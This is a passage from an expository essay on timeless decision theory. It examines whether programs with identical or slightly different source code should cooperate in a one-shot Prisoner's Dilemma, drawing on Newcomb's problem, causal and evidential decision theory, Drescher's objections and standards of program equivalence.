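# Timeless decision theory and source code: can programs that are not identical cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma?

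## The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between computer programs

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation first experimented with it in early 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners under interrogation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In the one-shot version, the players choose without communicating and never meet again, so neither can reward or punish the other later. Game theorists usually conclude that a rational player betrays.

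Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky developed from about 2009, departs from that verdict in at least one case. Under TDT, an agent chooses as though it were determining the output of its own computation everywhere that computation runs, so it cooperates with an exact copy of itself. Unlike people, computer programs can easily be copied, either exactly or with a single character changed.

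### The payoffs and the case for defecting

Each player either cooperates or defects. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the player whose moves label the rows.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player 6 rather than 5 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Because defecting is better in both cases, game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. Players need to know only their own payoffs to reason this way, but if both do, they get 1 each when they could have had 5 each. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing their own move alone.

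The payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma represent everything the players care about, including guilt and sympathy. Someone who would hate to exploit a cooperator does not value that outcome at 6, so their sympathy changes the game rather than solving it. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (Yudkowsky 2008) gives an example designed to rule out sympathy as a solution. Humanity and a machine that values only paperclips compete for a substance that cures a fatal disease and can also be made into paperclips. Two billion people live if both cooperate, one billion if both defect, and three billion if only humanity defects. The dilemma remains because few people would feel much guilt about depriving the machine of two paperclips.

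### What a twin changes

Suppose the other player is a psychological twin, who reasons in the same way from the same considerations, and both players know this. They sit in separate rooms, and neither can affect what the other does. Two theories of rational choice give opposite advice in this case.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause, including the twin's move. If the twin cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 5*q* and defecting is worth 6*q* + (1 − *q*), or 5*q* + 1. Defecting is therefore worth 1 more whatever the value of *q*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating "auspicious but not efficacious" because it would be good evidence that the twin cooperates too but would not cause the twin to do so.

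Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. Here that depends on the probability *p* that the twin makes the same move as the agent, given the agent's move. Cooperating is worth 5*p*, and defecting is worth 6(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 6 − 5*p*. If the twin is certain to match, *p* is 1, so cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth 1. Cooperating is the better choice whenever *p* is above 0.6.

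Both calculations are arithmetically correct. The decades-long disagreement is about which probabilities to use. It applies unchanged to machines, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the same divergence for two identical copies of an AI agent.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of this disagreement is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor, whom forum writers usually call Omega, has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. A follower of CDT takes both boxes, because doing so yields $1,000 more whatever the prediction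 was. A follower of EDT takes only the opaque box, because that choice is excellent evidence that the million is there. Defenders of CDT concede that one-boxers leave richer, but reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. Some add that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, even though the act itself remains a mistake.

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. In Lewis's version, each prisoner may take or leave $1,000, and receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* prisoner leaves the $1,000. The table above has the same structure with smaller payoffs, since each player may take or decline 1, and receives a separate 5 exactly when the other player declines. The other prisoner's decision plays the role of the prediction in Newcomb's problem. Lewis noted that a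 good way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of them in the same predicament and watch, and the other prisoner is a replica of sorts, though usually a rough one.

Even a rough replica is often reliable enough to make the two theories disagree. Lewis calculated that they disagree once the replica's reliability exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the small prize divided by the large one. With his dollar amounts this threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. With payoffs of 1 and 5 it is 0.6, the figure reached above. Lewis himself would have defected however alike the prisoners were, and however certain they were of deciding alike, because neither prisoner's choice affects whether the other betrays him. Some philosophers, including Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez, deny that the two puzzles are as close as Lewis thought.

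### Superrationality and the objection from symmetry

Douglas Hofstadter took the other side. In a 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), he described writing to twenty friends and asking each for a single move, to be played against all nineteen others. Two cooperators would earn $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator would earn $5 and leave the cooperator with nothing. Universal cooperation would have paid everyone $57, and universal defection $19. Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15.

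Hofstadter had hoped that all twenty players would cooperate. He argued that if reason alone determines the answer, everyone who reasons properly will reach the same one, just as two children who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without influencing each other. Perfectly rational players will therefore either all cooperate or all defect, and each should cooperate because each gets $57 if all cooperate and only $19 if all defect. Hofstadter called players superrational if they are rational, rely on the others being rational, rely on the others relying on everyone's rationality, and so on without end.

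The standard reply is that symmetry rules out only the outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects. Mutual defection is as symmetrical as mutual cooperation, so a believer in dominance can grant that both players will act alike and conclude that both will defect. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), one of the language models, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced this argument when told that the other player was 100% similar to it. It reasoned that defecting was dominant, that an identical reasoner would notice this too, and that both would therefore defect.

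Getting from "we will act alike" to "I should cooperate" requires a further premise, that a player should choose as though the only options were mutual cooperation and mutual defection. EDT accepts this premise because each act is evidence that the other player will do the same, while CDT rejects it. This is their main disagreement here, and making the players more similar does not settle it.

Hofstadter's argument also depends heavily on the word "rational". Two players can both be called rational and still have different goals or decide by different procedures, and then neither has much reason to expect the other to make the same choice. For example, one of Hofstadter's own friends cooperated because of a coin toss, and another because he did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues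 (2014) call it controversial, "to say the least", that knowing the other player is similarly able is enough to justify cooperating.

The forum post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a more careful version of the idea, starting with an atom-by-atom replica and then altering it. If the replica has a different hair colour, height or taste in food, the reason for cooperating with it seems unchanged. The two players only need to make decisions about Prisoner's Dilemmas in the same way. This seems right but incomplete, because nobody can say exactly which features of a human being are part of how they make decisions and which are as irrelevant as hair colour.

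### Players that are programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines an open-source game as one in which each participant submits a program that receives the source code of the opponent's program and returns a move. Source code is the text of a program as its author wrote it. The programs here are deterministic, meaning that a program always returns the same output for the same input.

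Source code usually contains comments, which are notes for human readers. In Python, for instance, the machine skips everything on a line after a hash sign, so adding `# written on a Tuesday` does not alter any step that the machine carries out. However, a program that takes its opponent's source code as input receives a string of characters that includes the comments, and it can either ignore them or act on them.

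A program can also inspect its own text. The simplest arrangement is for the organiser of the game to give both texts to both players. But a program can also reconstruct its own text without help, by a technique called quining. The program stores a template of its text with one gap, and its instructions fill the gap with a quoted copy of the template. This produces the program's complete text, including comments. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that this always works: for any computable procedure that takes a program's text as input, some program behaves just as that procedure would if given the program's own text.

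Such players are older than the forum debates about TDT. In the 1980s the economist Ken Binmore considered games in which Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, exchange coded descriptions of themselves before play, though he still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. The philosopher Peter Danielson later designed players that could run one another's code. Programs that do this may never finish, a risk human players do not face. This can happen if one program runs its opponent in order to copy its move, while the opponent runs the first program in order to do the opposite. A workable player has to reach a decision against many different opponents, including copies of itself.

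### Being a copy, reading the code, and seeming similar

Discussions of cooperation between programs often run together three states of knowledge that support cooperation for different reasons.

An agent can know that the other player is a copy without seeing any code, for example because a trustworthy organiser says so. Two deterministic programs with the same text and the same input must return the same output, so the payoffs of 6 and 0 are impossible and only 5 and 1 remain. This is the twin case without any doubt that the players will choose alike. It does not by itself refute CDT, whose followers still treat the other program's output as fixed and defect.

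The Prisoner's Dilemma changes when the players are programs that can read each other's source code before moving. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, contrasts such programs with players who are opaque to each other, for whom defecting is dominant. The dominance argument compares two acts while holding the opponent's move fixed, but if that move depends on the code the opponent reads, submitting a different program may change it. For example, a clique program cooperates only with programs whose source code exactly matches its own, so anyone who submits a defector instead loses its cooperation. Even a committed causal decision theorist could therefore have reason to submit a cooperative program. This influence comes from choosing the program before the game, since nothing a program outputs can change what its opponent has already read.

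Merely believing that the other player is similar is a weaker position than either of these. The agent has no proof of a match and cannot make its move depend on the other's code. It has only an estimate, which may be poor. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that two prisoners who know little about how the other makes decisions should both defect. A stated degree of similarity does not determine the choice on its own either. When told that the other player was 80% similar, Claude Haiku 4.5 defected on one occasion, citing dominance, and cooperated on another, after calculating an expected payoff of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting.

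A program can move between these states of knowledge during a single game. It may begin with the vague belief that its opponent resembles it, then read the opponent's code and find that it matches its own in every character. It then knows that it faces a copy. Or it may find that the only difference is a comment giving the opponent a different name. It then knows a great deal about the opponent, including that the opponent is not strictly a copy. An added instruction to defect against this particular program would clearly break the match between them, while a difference in hair colour between human twins clearly would not. It is less clear whether the comment does, which raises the general question of what differences between two programs destroy the case for cooperating.

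## How a timeless decision theory agent reasons about an exact copy

This section lays out the full case for cooperation between two identical programs before considering whether a comment in the source code undermines it. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) develops the concepts needed for that case from an example that involves no choice, only two calculators and a multiplication that nobody has done yet.

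### Two calculators and one unknown product

Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, will multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment and display the result. No signal can travel between them in time. An inspector has already checked every transistor in both machines and confirmed that each will do this multiplication. She has not worked out the answer, but a reliable source tells her that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she considers the two equally likely.

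She naturally expects the displays to match. This expectation is surprisingly hard to represent in a causal diagram, the standard tool for reasoning about causes, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out in detail. A causal diagram has a node for each variable and arrows running from causes to effects. Under the diagram's rules, if two variables do not influence each other and someone already knows all the causes they share, learning one variable should tell that person nothing more about the other.

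This works well for ordinary uncertainty. Suppose someone seals the same number in two envelopes and sends one to Mongolia and one to Neptune. At each place, someone rolls a die and adds the result to the number. The two sums are correlated because they share a number. But anyone who already knows that number learns nothing about the sum on Neptune from the sum in Mongolia, because the two die rolls are independent.

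The same rule fails for the calculators. The inspector already knows every physical fact that determines the displays, so the rule implies that her remaining uncertainty about them should be independent. She should then give a probability of one quarter to the displays reading 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune. Yudkowsky points out that she might gladly pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if Mongolia shows 669,186, and another $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if Neptune shows 669,168. But she would not pay even 10 cents for a ticket that wins $100 if both happen, although independence would make that ticket worth $25. She should also be happy to pay $2 for a ticket that wins $2.10 if either happens, because exactly one of them must. If she believed the displays were independent, she would value this ticket at about $1.58 and turn down a certain profit of 10 cents.

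The remedy is to add a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each display. This logical node stands for the unknown output of a fixed computation. The inspector cannot observe it directly, but she can learn its value by reading either display or by doing the multiplication on paper. She then knows what both displays will show. The remaining uncertainty, such as the chance that stray radiation has hit one of the circuits, is independent again.

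Yudkowsky argues that someone can assign a probability to a product they have not calculated, though some statisticians would object that the product is a fixed number and has no probability. He offers a choice between being shot if the product is 669,186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. A sensible person who has not done the multiplication picks the first option, and so treats the product as having a probability. Yudkowsky also warns against reading the new arrows as physical influences on the displays. The node represents something the inspector does not know, so someone who immediately saw every consequence of their beliefs would not need it.

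### Algorithms and computations

An algorithm is a procedure whose output can vary with its inputs, such as "multiply by *X*". Setting *X* to 987 and supplying 678 as the input gives a computation, which has no remaining inputs and so only one output. The argument about the calculators depends on this distinction, because two working calculators are guaranteed to show the same number only if they run the same computation, not just the same algorithm.

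A program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma is an algorithm in this sense, and it becomes a computation only together with all its input. Suppose the organiser gives one copy the input "you are player 1" and the other the input "you are player 2". The copies then have the same text but run different computations, and if the program were written to cooperate only as player 1, their outputs would differ. In the argument below, an exact copy therefore has the same text and receives the same input.

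### The agent's own decision as a node

Pearl's diagrams distinguish between seeing something and doing it. A wet sidewalk is some evidence of rain, but not to someone who has just poured water on it. To represent the pouring, Pearl deletes the arrows into the node for wetness, sets the node to "wet", and follows the arrows out of it. The sidewalk becomes more slippery, but the probability of rain doesn't change. Philosophers call the result a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if something were different. In this framework, CDT treats the agent's action the same way Pearl treats the pouring.

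Yudkowsky objects that removing the incoming arrows makes the agent's decision look as if it had no causes, although people predict one another's decisions all the time and an agent is as much a part of the physical world as a sidewalk. He proposes that the agent represent its decision as the output of a computation, with a logical node like the one for the product, which matters when the computation runs in more than one place.

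Yudkowsky's example is Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. Experimenters copy Andy at 7 a.m. and put the copy through Newcomb's problem. They fill the opaque box or leave it empty depending on what the copy does, and the original Andy makes his own choice at 8 a.m. Andy and his copy are like the two calculators. An onlooker who knows Andy's full initial state but cannot work out what he will do should still expect the two choices to match, so the onlooker's diagram needs one logical node with an arrow to each choice. Yudkowsky then asks Andy to use the same diagram. So far this covers only what Andy should believe, and Yudkowsky notes that someone could accept such a diagram without accepting TDT.

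### The decision rule

TDT adds a rule for choosing. The 2010 paper describes it in words but postpones the formal version, because Yudkowsky wanted to add further steps first, and the paper ends without giving one. However, he had already written the core of the rule as a single formula in 2009:

argmax (*A* in Actions) of Σ (*O* in Outcomes) Utility(*O*) × *P*(this computation yields *A* □→ *O* | rest of universe)

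| Part of the formula | Meaning | In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| argmax (*A* in Actions) | Return the action with the highest score | Cooperate or defect |
| Σ (*O* in Outcomes) | Add up over everything that might happen | The four cells of the payoff table |
| Utility(*O*) | How much the agent values an outcome | 5, 0, 6 or 1 |
| this computation yields *A* | The computation now evaluating the formula has output *A* | The logical node has the value "cooperate" or "defect" |
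| □→ | "If that were so, this would follow": set the node by hand and trace the arrows out of it | Both players' moves follow from the node |
| *P*(... \| rest of universe) | Probability, given what else the agent knows | The agent knows that the other player is an exact copy |

"This computation" refers to the computation evaluating the formula, so the formula refers to itself. This self-reference is legitimate for the same reason that a program can reconstruct its own text. The last row also requires the agent to account for what it knows about its own starting state. Two copies have a common origin, but an agent that already knows its own code learns nothing more from that origin, so only the unknown output still links the two players.

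CDT, EDT and TDT all calculate expected utility and differ only in the probabilities they use. EDT conditions on the agent's act, CDT intervenes on the agent's physical action, and TDT intervenes on the output of the agent's computation.

### The twin dilemma, calculated

In the diagram for two exact copies, one logical node stands for the program's output on its input. Arrows run from this node to each player's move, and the two moves together determine the payoffs.

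The agent first sets the node to "cooperate". Both moves are then "cooperate", and the agent gets 5. It then sets the node to "defect", which makes both moves "defect" and gives it 1. Since 5 is more than 1, the computation returns "cooperate". The other copy goes through the same steps and returns the same answer, so each agent gets the 5 it calculated.

A single node determines both copies' moves, so one copy can't cooperate while the other defects. The payoffs of 6 and 0 therefore don't affect TDT's decision, and it would give the same answer if the reward for exploiting a cooperator were 600 instead of 6.

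Yudkowsky's paper does not contain this calculation. He promises mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in the short abstract, and a review of the dilemma that formalizes Hofstadter's superrationality in the long one, but none of the thirteen sections is about the dilemma. Section 2 mentions it only in passing, to contrast it with a game in which one player has no dominant move. The calculation above therefore combines the 2009 formula with the paper's argument about Andy, which concerns Newcomb's problem. Extending that argument to the Prisoner's Dilemma is a short step, because Andy's simulation is related to him in the same way that the other player is related to the agent.

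EDT also arrives at 5 and 1 here, but Yudkowsky uses an imaginary medical case to show how TDT differs. In this case, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who do not. A gene causes both the abscesses and the habit of chewing, while gum itself lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among carriers of the gene and from 11% to 8% among everyone else. A simple EDT agent gives up gum because chewing is evidence of having the gene, although some defenders of EDT dispute this. A TDT agent chews because no causal arrow runs from the output of its decision to its genes. It cooperates with its copy because the same computation determines both moves, and a correlation from some other source would not be enough.

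### Where the causal calculation differs

When a CDT agent facing its copy compares its options, it varies only its own move. The probability of the copy's move stays the same, so defecting always has an expected payoff 1 higher than cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) say in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that the mistake is holding one player's action constant while varying the other's. Neither action causes the other, but it is logically impossible for the two to differ.

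Yudkowsky describes a causal decision theorist called Bob, who watches a thousand rounds of Newcomb's problem. Whenever Bob sees a player take only the opaque box, he correctly predicts that it will contain a million dollars. When his own turn comes, he drops the model that worked for the other players and calculates as though the contents of the box had nothing to do with his choice.

Bob also imagines a world that he can rule out. In the twin dilemma, this is the world in which he defects, his copy cooperates, and he collects 6. One computation would have to give two different outputs, as if 678 × 987 were 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune. Yudkowsky objects that this world is "visibly inconsistent", because Bob knows while he is imagining it that both players run the same computation. Reasoning about an impossibility is fine when one has not yet recognised it as impossible. Mathematicians,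 for example, could reason coherently about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false until someone proved it true.

A causal decision theorist has a reasonable reply, and Yudkowsky gives a version of it himself. Suppose an outside force presses the button for one of the players. The moves can then differ without contradiction, and the player whose "defect" button is pressed does better by 1. Interventions in causal diagrams always override the usual causes in this way. Pouring water on a dry sidewalk does so, and nobody objects that Pearl's example is contradictory. A causal decision theorist could even accept the diagram with the logical node and then intervene further down, on the physical move.

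The disagreement is therefore about what "what if I defected?" means. Yudkowsky takes it to mean "what would happen if my computation had the output 'defect'?" A causal decision theorist takes it to mean "what would happen if this particular machine defected, whatever the cause?" Yudkowsky's reading seems better for a program, because a program's decision is whatever its computation returns, and a stray particle flipping the result afterwards would be a malfunction. But this argument relies on a view of what a decision is, which a causal decision theorist can consistently reject.

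Soares and Fallenstein observe that CDT gives the right advice to a programmer who can alter one of the agents after the copying but before the game. The programmer should make that agent defect, because it is then no longer a copy and the other agent will not change with it. If the original is cooperative, the altered agent collects 6 instead of 5. But a programmer who is writing an agent that will later face a perfect copy of itself should make it cooperate, because any change to the code will appear in both players.

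### Doing better, and trying it once

Yudkowsky's main argument for TDT is that its followers end up better off. To answer the objection that the set-up simply rewards irrationality, he restricts the comparison to problems in which the outcome depends only on the decision an agent makes or is going to make. This rules out a predictor who punishes people for believing in CDT, but allows a game against one's own copy, in which any deterministic program gets 5 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, whatever its reasoning.

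The philosopher James Joyce gives a well-known defense of causal decision theory using two characters, Rachel and Irene. Rachel takes the extra thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem and ends up poorer than Irene, who leaves it. Rachel admits that she would like to have been Irene's type, but she envies Irene's options rather than her choice, since the million was there for Irene. In the twin dilemma, a causal agent would say that it had the bad luck to meet a defector and made the best of it. This is consistent, but it sounds odd when the defector is the agent's own copy and defects for the same reasons.

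Yudkowsky also argues that only a timeless agent's predictions hold up when it tests them by trying something different. Suppose a causal agent thinks its copy is as likely to cooperate as not. It then expects 2.5 from cooperating and 3.5 from defecting. If it cooperates once out of curiosity, its copy does too, and it gets 5. If it defects, it gets 1. A timeless agent expects 5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, which is correct. A causal agent that is certain it will defect correctly expects 1 from defecting, but it wrongly expects 0 from cooperating.

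This is a good argument against careless causal reasoning, but it does not prove TDT. In any single round, an agent sees only the result of what it did, and an agent that cooperates out of curiosity is no longer running quite the same decision process as before. Yudkowsky concedes that no observation can settle what would have happened if the agent had decided differently, and that this applies to TDT as much as to its rivals.

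### Drescher's objections

The AI researcher Gary Drescher doubted that TDT justified its conclusion. Under its rule, an agent that sets its own node also sets every other instance of the computation to match. But the two sides disagree about whether an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma that supposes it defects should also suppose that its copy does, and they have the same disagreement about Newcomb's problem. A theory that builds this link into its diagram could be assuming its answer instead of deriving it. Drescher had made a similar criticism of the philosopher John Leslie's 1991 proposal that agents should choose as though they were also choosing for others of similar causal structure. He thought the problem would become more serious for programs that only roughly resemble each other.

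The calculator example partly answers this objection. The inspector needs a shared node to make sensible bets, even before the question of decisions arises, so the node is not an invention for getting cooperation out of the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the example does not justify intervening on that node rather than on the physical move. For this, Yudkowsky relies on the other arguments: the inconsistency of Bob's imagined world, the special treatment Bob gives himself, and the better results. Drescher's objection seems right insofar as the diagram leads to cooperation only when combined with a view about what choosing is.

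Drescher later found a more technical problem. TDT lets an agent treat its choice as settling every computation that depends on its own, and Drescher asked what "depends" means. Yudkowsky first answered, roughly, that another computation depends on the agent's if supposing the agent's output lets one infer something about the other output. Drescher then described a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor puts a million dollars in the large box if exactly one of two things is true: its simulation of the agent takes only that box, or a certain far-off digit of pi is zero. The agent sees the million, so it can infer that the digit is not zero if it takes only the large box, and that the digit is zero if it takes both. On Yudkowsky's definition, the digit depends on the agent's choice, so an agent that badly wanted the digit to be zero would take both boxes to make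 it so, which is absurd because nobody can choose the digits of pi.

Yudkowsky accepted that the theory was unfinished here and suggested two repairs. One was to work out which mathematical facts make which others true, so that a diagram of mathematics would have directed arrows, like a diagram of physical causes. The other, which he preferred, was to treat facts learned by observation differently from facts learned by proof. The agent knows about the combination of its choice and the digit only because it has looked in the box. It should therefore draw the box as an effect of both the simulated choice and the digit. Changing the choice then changes the contents of the box but not the digit of pi.

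Drescher was not convinced that observation could be clearly separated from proof. If someone reads the result of a proof on an automatic theorem prover's screen, they could be said to have learned it by mathematics or by observation. One could even regard the universe as a computer working out the consequences of its own laws, which would make every observation a piece of mathematics. Yudkowsky granted that his rule looked somewhat ad hoc.

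In a useful Prisoner's Dilemma example from the exchange, Omega, a reliable predictor, tells an agent that the agent and Agent X will make the same move. Agent X turns out to be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. In Yudkowsky's view, the agent has no reason to cooperate, because Omega worked out the two moves separately and the paper would read "Defect" whatever the agent did. The case is different if the agent examines two pieces of code and establishes that they must return the same output before knowing what that output is. Others in the discussion argued that the reason for the match is irrelevant, because Omega's guarantee leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection. That reasoning works if the agent knows nothing about Agent X, but it fails for the piece of paper, since cooperating would make Omega's statement false. An exact copy is a clear case of the kind of match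 found by examining code, because the agent can know that the moves will agree without knowing what they will be.

### Supposing an output that a program does not give

Like the theory it criticises, TDT has the awkward feature of evaluating some actions by considering impossible worlds. The agent in the twin dilemma is deterministic and will cooperate. When it set its node to "defect" and calculated a payoff of 1, it assumed that a fixed computation returned something it does not return, which is as impossible as 678 × 987 being 669,168.

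Yudkowsky openly says that every option an agent considers except the one it takes is logically impossible, and he attributes most of the confusion about Newcomb's problem to this. He claims that a causal agent imagines worlds it already knows to be impossible, while a timeless agent does not know which of its imagined worlds is real until it finishes the calculation. Even if an agent can guess what it will do, it does not know for certain as long as further thought might change its mind.

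This difference is real but fragile. A program that has read about TDT and recognises itself in the description could become almost certain that it will cooperate before it has compared the options. Proving that it will cooperate would be worse. Defecting would then contradict what it had proved, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so it could prove both "if I defect, I get 100" and "if I defect, I get nothing". An agent that used such proofs to compare its options could end up making any choice.

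Conditional probabilities do not solve the problem either. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if the world is deterministic and an agent describes it accurately enough, every action the agent will not take has a probability of zero, and probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. Adding a little randomness can make things worse. They describe an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had damaged it. When it considers taking the best action, it concludes that in that case it must be damaged and would pay a considerable sum to be reset. It may therefore reject the best action because taking it would be evidence of damage.

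The agent needs a way to suppose a different output and work out what would change with it and what would stay the same. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that a satisfactory theory of this kind of reasoning "does not yet exist". TDT offers part of one by specifying which node to set, but the agent must already have the right diagram. The story in a philosopher's puzzle usually supplies that diagram. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had no general method for drawing diagrams in which computations depend on one another, are uncertainly correlated, or reason about one another without running one another in full.

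Two exact copies with the same input avoid most of this difficulty because both moves clearly come from one node. If the programs differ by even a single character, someone has to decide whether they still share a node before the formula can be applied.

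## When two different texts count as the same program

Whether two programs with different texts share a logical node depends on what counts as the same program, and programmers and logicians use several standards.

### Five standards, from strict to loose

The strictest standard is **identical text**. A clique program applies it in a single line:

```python
return "C" if their_source == my_source else "D"
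```

One extra space anywhere in the other program is enough to make this comparison fail.

A looser standard asks for **identical text after deleting comments and renaming variables**. Both of these programs add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*:

```python
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        s = s + i
    return s
```

```python
def total(n):
    # written on a Tuesday
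    result = 0
    for k in range(1, n + 1):
        result = result + k
    return result
```

The second text becomes identical to the first if you delete the comment and rename `result` to `s` and `k` to `i`. The machine carries out the same steps in the same order for both.

The next standard ignores the steps and asks only for **provably the same output on every input**. This program meets it, although it contains no loop:

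```python
def total(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

For *n* = 0, all three programs return 0. Going from *n* to *n* + 1 adds *n* + 1 to the loop's result and the same amount to the formula's, because (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2 − *n*(*n* + 1)/2 = *n* + 1. The programs therefore agree on every whole number from 0 upwards. But given −2, the loop returns 0 and the formula returns 1, so whether two programs are equivalent depends on which inputs they might receive.

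Two programs can also give **the same output on every input without anyone being able to prove it** from a given set of axioms. Compare a program that always cooperates with this one:

```python
def play(n):
    if proves_contradiction(n):
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

`proves_contradiction` decodes the number *n* into text and checks whether that text is a valid proof of 0 = 1 from the standard axioms of arithmetic. If the axioms are consistent, no such proof exists and the program cooperates on every input. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency. So an agent that reasons only from these axioms can check any particular *n*, but it can never prove that the program always cooperates. Stronger axioms would allow the proof, but they could not prove the same thing about a program that searched for contradictions in those stronger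 axioms.

The loosest standard asks only for **the same output on the present problem**. In a forum discussion of TDT, one commenter imagined an agent that behaves exactly like a TDT agent unless there is a walrus nearby, in which case it tries to train the walrus to fight crime:

```python
def play(situation):
    if "walrus" in situation:
        return train_walrus()
    return tdt(situation)
```

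This program and `tdt` are not equivalent, but they give the same output whenever the situation contains no walrus.

### What a shared node requires

Yudkowsky comes to this question through Newcomb's problem. The predictor in his main example runs an exact copy of Andy, but a predictor could get the same final answer sooner by leaving out any part of Andy's reasoning that provably has no effect on it. Yudkowsky compares this to a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, whose teacher told him to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw at once that the numbers form 50 pairs that each add up to 101, so he reached the correct total of 5050 without doing the additions one by one.

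Yudkowsky gives a rule for such cases. Let *A* be the statement that Andy's computation returns "one box", and *B* the statement that the predictor's shortcut does. If *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as likely as *A*. If not-*A* also implies not-*B*, the two are equally likely, and the agent may as well draw a single node for both. Andy should then not imagine a world in which he takes one box and the shortcut predicts two.

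In the Prisoner's Dilemma, *A* and *B* become "my program cooperates on its input" and "the other program cooperates on its input". To apply the rule, TDT needs only a proof that the two programs' outputs agree on the problem at hand. The programs can have different texts, take different steps and run at different speeds. They can also disagree on other inputs, because a node stands for one computation with its inputs fixed, so the requirement is weaker than provable equivalence on every input.

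Taken literally, however, the rule counts too many programs as the same. In ordinary logic, any two statements that an agent has proved imply each other. So once an agent has proved that it will defect, its move is "equivalent" even to that of Agent X, the piece of paper. To avoid this, the agent must be able to link the two outputs without relying on what they are. The commenter who invented the walrus agent saw this, and thought that making such a link would be "crazy-hard" in general but much easier if the two agents really were the same.

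Yudkowsky was not satisfied with this part of his theory because he thought causal diagrams were poorly suited to representing proofs. Knowing the first event in a chain of causes usually leaves some doubt about the last, and learning about the events in between reduces that doubt, but the first statement in a chain of proofs already settles the last. He left the problem of combining the two kinds of uncertainty to later work.

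### Yen and walruses

The same commenter also imagined a TDT agent with an extra step that converts every dollar amount into yen. At 150 yen to the dollar, an agent facing its twin would compare 750 with 150 instead of 5 with 1. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number never changes which is highest, so the converted agent provably makes the same choice as the original. The proof would fail if, for example, a later step treated all amounts above 100 as equally good, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection would then tie in yen but not in dollars.

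Outputs can also differ in their labels. In Yudkowsky's chewing-gum case, one person's reasoning ends with "Mary should chew gum" and another's with "Norman should chew gum". He argues that these are in a sense the same computation, since replacing each name with "I" gives the same conclusion. He is more cautious about whether they *provably* give the same answer, but thinks they might if the agents calculate expected utility precisely enough.

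The walrus agent is a different algorithm from the original, and the commenter was unsure whether this broke the link between their decisions. By Yudkowsky's rule, the decisions stay linked if both agents receive the same description of a situation without a walrus. Reading one condition is enough to prove that the extra branch will not run and that the walrus agent will return whatever `tdt` returns, without revealing what that is.

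It is still unclear how much changes when an agent supposes that its output is different. The question arises most clearly for functional decision theory (FDT), the 2017 successor to TDT, in which an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision function. As Levinstein and Soares explain in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, several physical systems can instantiate one function, so all of them change together in the scenarios that the agent imagines. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, asks in *On Functional Decision Theory* whether the function's outputs on other problems change too. If an agent that supposes it defects here can't assume that it would act as before elsewhere, it will sometimes choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

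TDT's distinction between algorithms and computations suggests an answer, which is to suppose that only the output on this problem is different. This would keep the walrus agent's behaviour around walruses out of the calculation. But nobody had written down rules for supposing that one output of a function changes while the others stay the same.

### Why no test works for every pair

It would be convenient to have a program, `same`, that could take any two programs and always say correctly whether they give the same output on every input. No such program can exist. Suppose that it did, and that someone used it to write this player, which reconstructs its own text by quining:

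```python
def contrary(x):
    if same(my_own_text(), 'def play(x): return "C"'):
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

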